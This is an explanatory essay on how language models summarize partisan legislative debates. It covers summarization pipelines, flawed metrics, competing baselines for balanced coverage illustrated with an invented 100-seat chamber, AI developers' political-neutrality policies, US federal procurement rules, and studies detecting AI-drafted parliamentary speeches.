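# Political even-handedness when language models summarize partisan legislative history

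## Legislative records and how language models summarize them

A legislative record consists of the official documents a parliament produces: transcripts of debates, texts of bills and amendments, committee reports, and lists of votes. These records are far too long for most people to read. *Who Speaks Matters* (Tritella, Pozzi and Palmonari, 2026) counted 40,416 speeches in the Italian Chamber of Deputies alone between October 2022 and February 2026. Members, officials, journalists and citizens can now instead read summaries written by large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

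Political opponents produced the legislative record while arguing with each other, and a summary can favor one of them without saying anything false. It can give one side's reasons and only the other side's conclusion, or describe a tax in the words of the party that wants to abolish it. Even-handedness means treating political sides by the same standard, and much of the difficulty is that people disagree about which standard to use. Judging a summary also takes some knowledge of what the record contains and what a model does with it.

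### What the record contains

The best-known part of a legislative record is the transcript, which in the United Kingdom is called Hansard. The Official Report directorate of the House of Commons produces the Commons edition, and the House of Lords has its own. The UK Parliament's *About Hansard (the Official Report)* describes it as "substantially verbatim", meaning that staff remove repetitions and obvious mistakes. Speeches appear online within about three hours. Hansard also shows how each member voted in a division, the British term for a recorded vote, and its staff report separately on the committees that examine bills. A University of Hull library guide also lists the Votes and Proceedings, the formal record of each day's business in the Commons.

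In the United States, the transcript of floor proceedings is the Congressional Record, which the Government Publishing Office publishes for every day that Congress sits. A permanent edition follows years later, sometimes with edited text, according to the Congressional Research Service's guide *Federal Legislative History* (2025). The Publishing Office issues the text of committee hearings separately, when committees supply it. It also publishes each version of any bill that moves forward, so readers can find the stage at which a phrase changed. Committee reports explain a bill's purpose and provisions. The House requires one when a committee sends a bill to the floor, but the Senate does not. The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate post the roll-call votes.

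Legislative records have large gaps. Subcommittees often debate and amend a bill at length, but usually nobody publishes a transcript. Most bills never reach full committee consideration, so the record of a typical bill may be little more than its text and its sponsor's name.

The rules of procedure of the European Parliament (2025) provide for four public records of a plenary sitting: minutes, texts adopted, a verbatim report and an audiovisual recording. A verbatim report service prepares the transcript, according to the European Parliament's *Debates and Video* page, and each speech appears in the language the member spoke. The rules also used to require a version in every official language. Members dropped that requirement with the European Parliament's *Amendment of Rule 181 on verbatim reports* (2012) and kept only a right to request the translation of an extract. Someone who wants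 to follow a whole debate in English now has to listen to the interpreters or translate the text. A model that summarizes the report in English translates and shortens it at the same time, so a reader cannot easily tell whether an error came from the translation or the shortening.

### Two meanings of "legislative history"

In ordinary use, a legislative history is an account of who proposed a measure, which committees handled it, how its wording changed, who voted for it, and why it passed or failed. American lawyers also use the phrase for the hearings, committee reports and floor debates that came before a statute. Courts may consult these materials to interpret the statute.

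Legislative history in the legal sense can affect how a court decides a case. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation* gives the example of *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979). The Civil Rights Act of 1964 made it unlawful to discriminate by race in hiring and training. An employer had adopted a plan to bring more Black workers into a training program, and the Supreme Court accepted that a literal reading of the Act would arguably forbid the plan. But Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, concluded from senators' statements and a committee report that Congress had not meant to forbid such plans, and the Court ruled for the employer.

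Courts that use legislative history generally give a committee report more weight than a floor speech, because the report reflects the collective view of members who worked on the bill rather than the view of one member. Some judges distrust the whole practice. Justice Antonin Scalia warned that legislators can manipulate the record, and Judge Harold Leventhal compared searching it to "looking over a crowd and picking out your friends".

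The two meanings of "legislative history" call for different summaries. In a history of a measure, an angry speech from the losing side may matter a great deal because it shows what the fight was about. A lawyer needs to know that courts give the same speech little weight. A summary that says "Congress intended" something based on one senator's remarks misleads both kinds of reader, and the lawyer may repeat the mistake in court.

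### What makes the record partisan

Members speak in debates to win colleagues' votes, gain voters' approval, or put a statement on record that a court may later quote. Justice Robert Jackson complained in 1951 that casual remarks in floor debates were "not always distinguished for candor or accuracy".

A legislative debate differs from a news article or a scientific paper because it has no main point that all its speakers would accept. A reporter has usually sorted through the conflicting accounts before an article appears, and the co-authors of a paper endorse the same conclusions, so a summarizer can look for the main point in either text. Tritella and colleagues observe that methods for weighing sources by their reliability assume that one answer is correct, while in parliament several legitimate viewpoints coexist.

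In a summary of legislative debate, the speakers' names are part of the content. "The bill will destroy jobs" may accurately report what an opponent claimed, but without the opponent's name it reads as the summary's own prediction. Repetition is also a poor guide to importance. If five members of one party make the same point, that may show only that the party had five speaking slots.

The arguments in a debate are also connected, and a summary can easily lose those connections. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, represent a debate as a network. Each provision of the proposal is a fixed point, and each argument from a speech supports or attacks either a provision or another argument. The three European Parliament debates in their dataset contained between 107 and 198 arguments each. Identifying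 the links is hard even for people. Coders with expertise in EU politics labeled pairs of arguments as support, attack or neither, and agreed on 76.6 percent of them. Two coders labeled each pair, and a third resolved disagreements.

### How a model shortens a debate

An extractive summary copies passages from the source. This prevents misquotation, but the passages may be unrepresentative or missing a sentence needed to understand them. An abstractive summary restates the source in new sentences. Language models mostly write abstractive summaries, which read better and can combine scattered remarks, but each restatement could change the meaning.

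The simplest way to summarize a legislative debate with a language model is to give it the whole transcript at once. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, call this flat summarization. They treat a debate as a sequence *I* of interventions (each one speaker's contribution) and the summary *D* as the output of a single step, *D* = *f*(*I*). However, models use long inputs unevenly and often neglect the middle.

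Staged, or hierarchical, summarization divides the task into steps. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues built, the model first summarizes each speech separately by filling in a fixed form with a headline, the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments for it, any proposals, and two or three quotations. It then writes the debate summary from the completed forms. In a longer variant, the model condenses the forms into four digests, one each for positions, issues, arguments and proposals, and writes the final text from those. Staging lets the model focus on each speech individually, but the final text is based on summaries of summaries. In the longer variant, the connection between a member's position and the reasons for it can be lost over several rewritings.

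Neither method suits someone who wants to answer a question from an archive. For that, developers use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds relevant passages and a model writes an answer from them. Tritella and colleagues built such a system, ParliamentRAG, for the Italian Chamber. They split the speeches into 151,073 passages and converted each into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. The program converts the user's question in the same way and looks for the closest passages. In parallel, it searches for legislative acts on the topic and retrieves speeches by the members who signed them.

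The program then ranks the passages it has found. Relevance to the question counts for 35 percent of a passage's score, political substance (as opposed to procedural talk) for 25, coverage of the parliamentary groups for 20, diversity for 15, and the speaker's authority on the topic for 5. Authority is itself a weighted sum of factors such as committee seats, signed acts, earlier speeches and profession. The developers set those authority weights by judgment rather than learning them from data. The member with the highest authority score in each group becomes its main voice. The model writes one section per group and joins the sections together. It writes placeholders instead of quotations, and the software replaces them with the exact words of the transcript.

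ParliamentRAG's developers compared it with NotebookLM, Google's tool for questioning a set of uploaded documents, on 15 policy topics. All of ParliamentRAG's quotations matched the transcript, compared with about 95 percent of NotebookLM's. Six experts, including parliamentary journalists and policy analysts, rated the two systems without knowing which was which. ParliamentRAG scored 4.66 out of 5 for perceived balance and NotebookLM scored 4.48, but the experts saw no difference in 72 percent of the comparisons, and the gap was not statistically significant. The test is also weak evidence of how NotebookLM would handle a whole archive, because it received passages that ParliamentRAG's search had selected.

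The quotation result is reliable because it follows from how the software works. The balance ratings deserve more caution because an answer with one section per group looks balanced but may present a seriously divided party as united behind its best-credentialed member.

### How researchers score a summary

Human grading is slow, so researchers rely on automatic scores. ROUGE counts how many short word sequences a summary shares with a reference text, which may be the source or a summary written by a person. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighboring words, so a summary that makes the same point in different words scores badly.

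BERTScore compares the meanings of two texts. It uses a language model to represent each word in context as numbers, then measures how closely the words of one text match those of the other. Low precision suggests that the summary adds material that is not in the source, and low recall suggests that it omits material from the source.

An entailment check uses a model to judge whether a summary's statements follow from the source text, so the check's accuracy depends on how well the model makes that judgment.

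Cunningham and colleagues tried ROUGE and BERTScore on a small invented debate about office spending, in which John strongly supports spending more on doughnuts, Paul thinks the proposal is a waste of money, and Ringo would spend the money on pastries.

| Summary of the debate | BERTScore | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful summary | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| John's and Paul's opinions reversed | 0.72 | 0.58 |
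| Ringo left out | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Legitimate paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.07 |

Both scores rank the fair paraphrase last, below a summary that swaps two names and so has John opposing his own doughnuts. This is a toy example, but the same problem applies to real debates because swapping two names hardly changes the wording. An entailment check is more likely to catch the swap, provided its model keeps track of who is speaking. A high score on the other two measures is weak evidence that a summary is fair.

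### Who uses these summaries in 2026

About 2,100 people at the European Parliament, roughly a fifth of the staff, use AI every day, according to The Next Web's *The European Parliament is building its own AI*. That figure covers all uses, including drafting speeches and amendments, and does not count summarizing separately. The Parliament has been testing an internal platform with a choice of models, partly to keep draft laws out of public chatbots. Its archive also has a chatbot that answers questions using historical documents.

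The Library of Congress wants an extra $5.4 million for an AI platform that would, among other things, analyze legislative data for the Congressional Research Service, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). The Service has already tried models for summarizing bills. Citizens and journalists can use ParliamentRAG on a public website.

### Selecting, wording and leaving out

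All these summarizers, human or machine, make the same three decisions. First, they select source material. Part of this happens before the writing starts, when a researcher picks the floor debate over the committee report or a search program retrieves only some of the speeches. Second, they choose words, which in a partisan record often means choosing between one side's vocabulary and the other's. Third, they omit parts of the material they selected, so a summary may give a speaker's position without the reasons for it, or describe an amendment without its exceptions.

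The doughnut debate shows all three. Suppose a summary reads: "Members clashed over wasteful spending on snacks." It selects the quarrel and leaves out the proposal that started it. It calls the spending "wasteful" without attributing that opinion to Paul. It also reduces John's support to the word "clashed" and omits Ringo's suggestion of pastries.

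## Competing standards for an even-handed summary

The one-line summary of the doughnut debate left Ringo out. Whether that was unfair depends on how much of the summary he should have had. He should have had a third of it if every speaker deserves equal space, but almost none if the only question was whether to buy doughnuts. Each answer depends on a baseline, which is the distribution of attention a reader uses to judge whether a summary is balanced or slanted.

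Standards for an even-handed summary differ in their baseline, the share *b* of the summary that they give each group. If a summary has *L* words and *w* of them present a group's case, its slant toward that group is *w*/*L* − *b*. The slant is positive if the group received more than its share and negative if it received less.

### An invented chamber of 100 seats

In an invented 100-seat chamber, party A holds 60 seats and supports a bill. Party B, with 30 seats, and party C, with 10, oppose it. Party A used 45 percent of the speaking time, B used 35 and C used 20. Members made 20 distinct arguments, 14 for the bill and 6 against. A model then writes a 300-word summary in which every word presents the case for or against the bill.

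| Baseline | How it divides the summary | Words for party A | Words for the opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal space for each party | Every party gets the same number of words | 100 | 200 |
| Equal space for each side | Supporters and opponents of the bill get the same number | 150 | 150 |
| Share of seats | In proportion to seats held | 180 | 120 |
| Share of speaking time | In proportion to time used in the debate | 135 | 165 |
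| Share of distinct arguments | In proportion to the number of different arguments made, with repeats counted once | 210 | 90 |
| Weight by evidence | In proportion to how well the evidence supports each argument | Depends on who weighs it | Depends on who weighs it |

Suppose the model gives the opposition 150 words. Each standard produces a different result, even though every calculation is correct. Counted by side, the summary is balanced. Counted by seats, the opposition has 30 words too many (a slant of +0.10), and counted by speaking time, it has 15 too few (−0.05). Party C's leader, who counts by party, complains that the opposition is 50 words short, while a supporter of the bill who counts arguments complains that it has 60 too many.

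No summary can satisfy every baseline, because the first five each require a different word count for the opposition. A compromise of 145 words, halfway between the lowest and highest figures, still misses both by 55 words, almost a fifth of the summary's length. So anyone who calls a summary of this debate slanted has to say which baseline they are using.

Some charges of slant are easier to defend than others, though. A summary that gave the opposition fewer than 90 words would give it too little by all five measures, and one that gave it more than 200 would give it too much by all five. Defenders of either summary could appeal only to the quality of the evidence.

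### The case for each baseline, and where it goes wrong

Equal space for each party protects small parties, which often raise objections that nobody else does. In the invented chamber, party C gets 100 words by this rule, compared with 60 by speaking time and 30 by seats. ParliamentRAG, the Italian system that writes one section per parliamentary group, leans toward this baseline. But the result depends on how politicians divide themselves into parties. If party B split in two, the opposition's space would rise from 200 words to 225, even if no member changed a vote or said anything new.

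One standard gives each side equal space. Members vote yes or no on a bill, so a citizen who wants to form an opinion needs the best case for each answer. Courts follow a similar idea when they hear both parties to a lawsuit. The standard works badly when there are three positions. If party B thinks the bill goes too far and party C thinks it does not go far enough, a summary that groups them as "opponents" makes them look like allies. Equal space also gives a single dissenter half the summary, however weak the dissenter's reasons.

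Dividing a summary's space by seats respects the voters, who chose 60 members of party A and only 10 of party C. It suits a reader who wants to know why the bill passed. But it gives the majority, which has already won the vote, most of the summary too. In a 300-word summary, a lone member who opposed the other 99 would get three words. A summary can also show which side was larger in one short sentence, such as "The bill passed by 60 votes to 40," and then follow some other rule for the rest.

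A summary can give each party space in proportion to its speaking time, which anyone can check against the transcript. But a party that is sure of winning may say little while its opponents talk for hours to delay the vote, and a proportional summary would then give the opponents more space for stalling.

If a reader mainly wants reasons, distinct arguments are a better unit than minutes, because a point made by five members counts once. But people count arguments differently. "It will create jobs in the north" and "it will create jobs in the south" could be two arguments or one. If someone counting more strictly merged party A's 14 arguments into 6, the opposition's space would grow from 90 words to 150. Even the expert coders working for Cunningham and colleagues often disagreed about how arguments were linked, and there is little reason to expect easier agreement on how many arguments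 there are. Counting also gives a trivial objection the same weight as a decisive one.

Weighting by evidence is meant to fix that. Someone gives each argument a weight, and each side's share is the sum of its weights divided by the total. Equal weights give the same result as counting distinct arguments. If a checker decides that party A's arguments are on average half as well supported as the opposition's, party A's weights total 7 and the opposition's total 6, so the opposition gets about 138 words. This is the best baseline for a reader who wants to know whether the bill is a good idea, because a party cannot gain space by repeating something false.

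Giving arguments space according to the evidence for them is also the baseline that gives the summarizer the most power. Many arguments in a legislature are about what is fair or whose interests matter, and evidence cannot settle those. Even for factual arguments, a reader has to trust whoever chose the weights. And if a poorly supported argument persuaded the members who decided the vote, a summary that gives it almost no room cannot explain the outcome.

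These rules all divide space, but none guarantees that the space is used well. A model could give party B exactly 90 words and fill them with that party's weakest points.

### When one side is wrong

Suppose a member of party B tells the chamber that the bill will cost the average household $400 a year. The official estimate, which every member has received, is $40. The summarizer can drop the claim, report it, or report it with a correction.

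A summary that omits party B's $400 figure might read "Party B objected to the cost". This is accurate, but it favors party B because the reader never learns that the figure was wrong by a factor of ten. If the figure dominated the debate, the summary also omits the main part of what happened.

The sentence "Party B said that the bill would cost households $400 a year" reports a claim without endorsing it, so its truth doesn't depend on what the bill costs. A simple check is to ask whether the sentence could still be true if the speaker was mistaken. Replacing "said" with "pointed out" makes the sentence fail this check, because people can only point out things that are true.

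Attribution keeps the summary accurate, but the summary may still mislead. A reader who sees the $400 claim next to party A's correct figure cannot tell which to believe. This is false balance, which gives a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one the same standing. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) calls it "both-sidesism" and lists it among the drawbacks of presenting every viewpoint equally.

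A summary should usually both report and correct a false claim that mattered in the debate, with wording such as "Party B said that the bill would cost households $400 a year; the official costing was $40." The correction should name its source so that the reader can check it. A forecast that later proved wrong was not a false statement when the member made it, so a summary that corrects it with later figures should say that they came later. A minor false claim that influenced nobody can be left out, like any other minor claim.

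A summary has to apply the same correction policy to every party. If parties A and B each made five false claims and the summary corrects only party B's, the summary is slanted even though every correction is accurate. Word counts do not reveal this slant and may even hide it, because a program that counts the words about party B will include the words that correct party B.

The summarizer must also correct only factual claims. If the same member adds that $40 is too much to ask of poor families, the official costing cannot settle the matter, and the summarizer should simply report the view. A commenter on *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a 2024 LessWrong post about the first version of that company's rules for its models, made a similar point that year, calling the habit of presenting both sides well-intentioned but crude and wanting models to be acutely aware of the difference between facts and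 values. That distinction helps with the $400 claim, but less with a statement such as "this tax punishes work", which mixes a prediction about behavior with a judgment about justice.

### What AI developers have written down

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published statements of how their models should handle politics. These statements affect the summaries of debates that users get, although neither company wrote them specifically for that purpose.

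The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* comes closest to naming a baseline. On topics with several perspectives, a model should make the best case for each position and divide its attention among them according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence are two baselines, and they can conflict. In the invented chamber, 60 percent of members accept the bill, but its supporters may have the worse evidence. OpenAI also does not say whose acceptance counts, and legislators, voters and experts may disagree. The commenter on LessWrong quoted a complaint that the early version let popular opinion determine attention and truth.

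Other passages in the Spec rule out some obvious kinds of slant. OpenAI counts "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as a way of steering users, and it also treats refusing to discuss a controversial subject as pursuing an agenda. It tells models to avoid "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists, but its example, whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, offers little guidance for summarizing a budget debate.

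For factual questions, OpenAI wants models to emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. For moral questions, it generally wants them to give context without taking a stance, with exceptions such as slavery and genocide. A request to summarize a debate does not fit neatly into either category, because what the members said is a matter of fact but much of it was moral argument. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a further revision on August 18, 2026, which clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

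Objectivity is a default in the Spec that users and developers can override, but *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can do so. A party's press officer may therefore ask for a one-sided summary and get one. It is more troubling for readers when a developer gives the instruction, because they may not be able to see it. In one of the Spec's examples, a developer tells the model to oppose affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the end user may not know. A party could build a one-sided debate summarizer the same way, although OpenAI's usage policies forbid some forms of intentional deception. For ChatGPT itself, OpenAI promises never to use its own hidden instructions to compromise objectivity on purpose. It also describes the Spec as a target for its models' behavior, so the text is weak evidence of how even-handed any particular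 summary will be.

Anthropic's standard is closer to giving each side equal space. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says it wants its model Claude to treat opposing viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Claude should also be factually accurate and comprehensive, prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones, and represent multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. The consensus condition is meant to prevent false balance. It works for the $400 claim, where the costing is clear, but in harder cases someone still has to decide whether a consensus exists.

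Anthropic also wants Claude to pass what it calls the Ideological Turing Test by describing each side's views in terms that side would recognize and support. The test is a useful addition to any rule about space, because Party B's members could read their 90 words and say whether those are the reasons they gave. But they might approve a version that leaves out their $400 mistake, so the test cannot replace fact-checking.

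These aims apply to Anthropic's own products, and developers who build on Claude can configure it differently. Anthropic publishes scores for how evenly its models answer mirrored political requests, but it concedes that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". It adds that a model is less likely to pass a test that measures more dimensions of even-handedness. The invented chamber shows why, since a summary can meet one baseline exactly but usually can't meet two at once.

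### The US federal rules

The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed on July 23, allows US federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires truthful answers that prioritize historical accuracy and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be nonpartisan and not to slant their answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model's outputs unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them.

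The order binds executive departments, military departments, independent establishments of the executive branch and wholly owned government corporations. It applies to AI companies only through their contracts with these bodies. Congress, the Library of Congress and the Congressional Research Service belong to the legislative branch, so the order does not cover the tools they buy to summarize bills. It would cover a model that an agency's lawyers bought to research a statute's legislative history. The order gives outsiders no right to enforce it, so a senator who thinks an agency's chatbot has distorted a debate cannot sue under it.

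In December, the director of the White House budget office issued detailed instructions, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). They require agencies to put the two principles into new contracts for language models, and into existing ones where practicable. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures, which had to include a way for staff to report outputs that violate the principles. National security systems are exempt. The guidance expires after two years unless the director decides otherwise.

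At a minimum, agencies must ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, technical documentation about the model, user guides and a channel for complaints. They may also ask for items such as the hidden instructions a model receives and the results of bias tests. Vought gives pairs of political prompts as an example of such a test. If a vendor refuses to fix a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the order the vendor pays the decommissioning costs. The Department of Energy's letter *Unbiased AI Principles* (May 2026) states that agencies must enforce both principles when they procure language models.

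An agency can't use these rules to decide whether the opposition in the invented chamber should get 90 words or 200. The ban on encoding partisan judgments covers only what developers do intentionally, so it is a poor fit for a summarizer that favors one side because of how it processes long transcripts. The disclosure rule is more useful, because a vendor that openly stated "this tool allots space by seats" would have a good argument that any resulting judgment was accessible to the user.

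The order's wording is also partisan. It calls DEI one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies and lists systemic racism and unconscious bias among the concepts involved. Supporters see the order as removing a bias that developers had added. Critics can answer that a neutrality rule is not neutral if its only named example of dogma comes from one side. Vought restates the principle without the words "such as DEI", but the order still contains them. If a legislator argues that a law perpetuates systemic racism, a summary that attributes the claim to the legislator should comply with the order, since truthfulness requires reporting it. A cautious vendor might still train a model to avoid the phrase, which would make the summary misstate the debate.

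### Can any summary be neutral?

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favoring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that nobody can fully achieve it. They reason that neutrality promotes values of its own, such as tolerance and civility, that moderation is also a political position, and that doing nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. For instance, a legislative archive that declined to summarize contested debates would leave readers with only the text of the law, which reflects the position of the side that won.

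They add technical reasons: people with political views produce the training data and rate the model's answers. A model's answers also vary from one run to the next, so it can be neutral on average but biased in a particular answer. In the invented chamber, a model that gave the opposition 90 words in half its summaries and 150 in the other half would average 120, in proportion to the opposition's share of seats, but no single summary would give the opposition 120 words.

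Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways for developers to approximate it. Applied to the invented debate, these would look roughly as follows.

| Approximation | What a reader of the debate would get |
|---|---|
| Refusal | No summary |
| Avoidance | The bill's title and the date of the vote, without the arguments |
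| Reasonable pluralism | Every reasonable position, with its reasons |
| Output transparency | A summary with a label describing its tilt |
| Uniform neutrality | The same summary whoever asks |
| Reflective neutrality | A summary that leans toward the reader's own party |
| System transparency | Published information about the tool's known biases |
| Neutrality through diversity | A choice of tools with different leanings |

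Each standard has drawbacks. Pluralism can make a summary long-winded and create false balance, and someone must decide which views are reasonable. Labels help readers judge a summary, but Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased models can influence even people who know about the bias. Reflective neutrality seems the worst choice for legislative history, because supporters of different parties would get different accounts of the same debate.

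Fisher and colleagues also tested how several models answered political questions. GPT-4o presented multiple viewpoints on 99.3 percent of the opinion questions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side on about 21 percent. But GPT-4o also classified the answers, including its own, and human annotators checked only 15 outputs per dataset, with 75 percent agreement. The test did not include summaries, so it provides little evidence of how these models would summarize a debate.

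Calling one summary "more neutral" than another has a clear meaning only once someone has chosen a baseline. For example, cutting the opposition's space from 150 words to 120 brings the summary closer to the shares of seats and arguments, but further from the shares of speaking time and from equal space for each side or each party. Any change between 90 and 200 words moves the summary closer to at least one baseline and further from another.

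The paper raises objections to its own argument, including that approximating neutrality may be undesirable, because people often prefer models that share their views, companies have free speech rights, and a full range of viewpoints can overwhelm readers. These points are somewhat persuasive for a private chatbot, but much less so for a parliament's own archive, which serves citizens of every party. Another objection is that the approximations are not always practical, since each requires giving up something users want.

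A more promising reply is that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible among people who share some values, such as tolerance. Neutrality of justification means defending political principles without assuming that one conception of the good life is superior. A parliament could similarly choose a baseline for summaries on grounds that all parties might accept, before anyone knows which side the next debate will favor. A party would have to accept the same rule after losing an election.

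Fisher and colleagues also argue that neutrality is hard to verify, because nobody can fully know a decision-maker's intentions or predict the consequences of a choice. That objection is weaker for summaries, because an auditor who knows the baseline can count the words given to party B without knowing what anyone intended.

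## Partiality in the record before anyone summarizes it

Comparing the number of words that the summary and the transcript give party B cannot reveal a slant in the transcript itself. If party B made its best case in a subcommittee that published no transcript, a summary can report the record accurately, satisfy any baseline from the previous section, and still omit that case. Historians try to catch such problems through source criticism, which means asking who made a document, why, and what they left out.

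### Four moments at which silences enter

The Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot argued in *Silencing the Past* (1995) that silences enter history at four moments: when people make sources, when they assemble archives, when they retrieve facts for a narrative, and when they decide in retrospect which events were significant. His main case was the Haitian Revolution of 1791 to 1804, in which enslaved people defeated France and founded a state. Few of the rebels left written accounts, and Western historians long gave the revolution little space even where sources existed.

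| Moment | In a legislative record | In a model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Making sources | Members speak, insert text or stay silent, and editors tidy the transcript | The model inherits the result |
| Assembling archives | Officials decide which proceedings to publish and digitize | Developers choose which documents the tool can search |
| Retrieving facts | A lawyer or historian picks out passages | A search program picks out passages, and the model uses some of them |
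| Assigning significance | Courts, politicians and historians decide what the law was about | The model chooses a headline and what to put first |

In practice the moments overlap. For example, after the Supreme Court relied on certain senators' statements in the *Weber* case, later lawyers had a reason to look up those statements and ignore others.

Trouillot's scheme is useful here because silences that arise at different moments need different remedies. A better search program, for example, may find a neglected speech but not a debate that nobody transcribed.

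### How parliaments shape their own record

Hansard's editors may tidy a speech, but under the House of Commons' definition they should leave out nothing that adds to its meaning. This editing rarely favors a party, but it makes a minister who stumbled through an answer seem almost as fluent as one who knew the subject. A summarizer should therefore not call a speaker "confident" based on a transcript.

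The US Congress gives its members more freedom. Representatives routinely ask permission to "revise and extend" their remarks, which lets them add material they never spoke. House rules allow only technical, grammatical and typographical corrections to the words they did speak. The House prints added material in a different typeface, and the Senate is supposed to mark it with a bullet. A developer who converts the Congressional Record to plain text can easily lose both markings.

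Majorities have more influence on the record because they largely decide what members debate. In the British House of Commons, government business takes priority at most sittings. In the US House, the majority's leaders control which bills reach the floor, and its committee chairs decide which bills get hearings. A minority party's bill may therefore leave almost no record, and a model that summarizes "this year's debate on housing" will mostly describe the majority's bills.

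The majority's staff also usually writes the committee report. Members who disagree can attach their own views, which appear after the main text. If a model summarizes the main text as "the committee found that the bill would lower costs", it presents one party's case as a finding of both. "The committee's majority argued" would be accurate. The difference matters especially to lawyers, who rely on these reports in court.

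Agenda control also affects the baselines. In the invented chamber, party B used 35 percent of the speaking time, but on a bill that party A chose to bring forward. A summary that allocates space in proportion to speaking time preserves party A's advantage in choosing what was debated.

### Speeches drafted by language models

Members have long read out words that someone else wrote. Smith (2026), in *MPs increasingly relying on digital asbestos*, complains that Canadian party leaders' offices supply members with talking points and that civil servants write speeches for backbenchers on certain bills. ("Digital asbestos" is the journalist's name for AI.)

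Language models now help write some legislators' speeches. *The Economist* used Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, to check contributions of more than 100 words in transcripts from legislatures in Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand, the United States and elsewhere. *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the program flagged as much as 20 percent of what members said in Canada's House of Commons in late 2025, the second-highest rate in the comparison. Smith reports that Australia's rate was about the same as Canada's and that the British House of Commons was at about 10 percent, with the House of Lords higher.

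Some Canadian members flatly denied using AI to write their remarks. The Conservative Luc Berthold told The Canadian Press that he uses it for research and will probably keep a sentence if it is really good. A flagged speech might therefore be written entirely by AI, or it might be a member's own argument with some AI-written sentences.

The detector may also be wrong. Smith thinks the Canadian figure is high, partly because detectors make mistakes and partly because Canadian members give so many formulaic speeches. Pangram's spokesperson claims that its detector wrongly flags only one human-written text in 10,000, according to a Semafor report excerpted in beSpacific's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026).

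A small test in Wales gives some independent support. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies*, Allen (2026) paired 300 extracts from the Welsh parliament before ChatGPT's release with 300 later ones of similar length and type, and ran them all through Pangram, an AI-text detector. Pangram flagged none of the earlier extracts and 43 of the later ones (14.3 percent). The rate rose from 1 percent in 2024–25 to 27 percent after the 2026 election, and the flagged speeches came from all the major parties.

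Finding no false alarms in 300 texts suggests that the true false-alarm rate is no higher than about 1 percent, so false alarms are unlikely to explain most of the 43. The comparison also partly addresses Smith's worry about formulaic speeches, since Welsh politicians presumably gave such speeches before ChatGPT too.

Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, built a detector for LLM-generated text in written statements from the UK Parliament and motions from the Swedish one. They avoided speeches because editors clean up the transcripts, which may still contain traces of spontaneous talk. For the British version, they took 1,400 human-written statements from 2014 to 2020, had a model summarize each one, and had models write new statements from the summaries. The detector learned a weight for each common word and word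 pair, positive if typical of the AI versions and negative if typical of the human ones. It flags a text when the weights add up to zero or more.

| UK written statements that the detector flagged | 2021 | 2022 | 2025 | January–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the whole statement | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Counting any statement with at least one flagged paragraph | 2.4% | 3.5% | 8.1% | 15.5% |

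ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the 2021 figures are almost certainly false positives. The paragraph rate had risen before ChatGPT could have had much effect, which suggests that some of the later increase reflects changes in subject or style. The whole-statement figures are more reliable but probably miss statements that AI wrote only in part. In Sweden, the whole-text rate rose from 0.03 percent in the 2021–22 session to 6.5 percent in 2025–26. Suvanto and colleagues searched the texts in both countries for acknowledgment of AI use and found none.

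Undisclosed AI drafting could tilt the record. In Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency*, researcher Peter Barclay warns that AI may change a document's intended tone or introduce errors. For *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran the entire Congressional Record for the two most recent Congresses through Pangram, an AI-text detector. Decker reports that AI-written speeches were substantially more socially progressive, even after controlling for the legislator's ideology, but found no such difference in the bills that members proposed.

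Decker's result may reflect members using AI more for certain kinds of speech, such as tributes to local groups, rather than models changing anyone's position. *how does congressmember use ai*, a LessWrong post that tracked words typical of AI in congressional speech, found them both in debates over laws and in remarks aimed at local voters. The debates are what matter for summarizing a particular bill, but a figure for the whole Record combines them with the remarks to voters.

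A member who reads out a speech takes responsibility for it, whoever drafted it, so "the member argued" is still accurate. But a speech the member didn't write is weaker evidence of what the member thought. If ten members ask the same language model for a speech against a tax, the record may contain the same argument ten times in slightly different words, and a summarizer could mistake that for ten people reaching the same conclusion independently.

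### The Graham–Kyl colloquy

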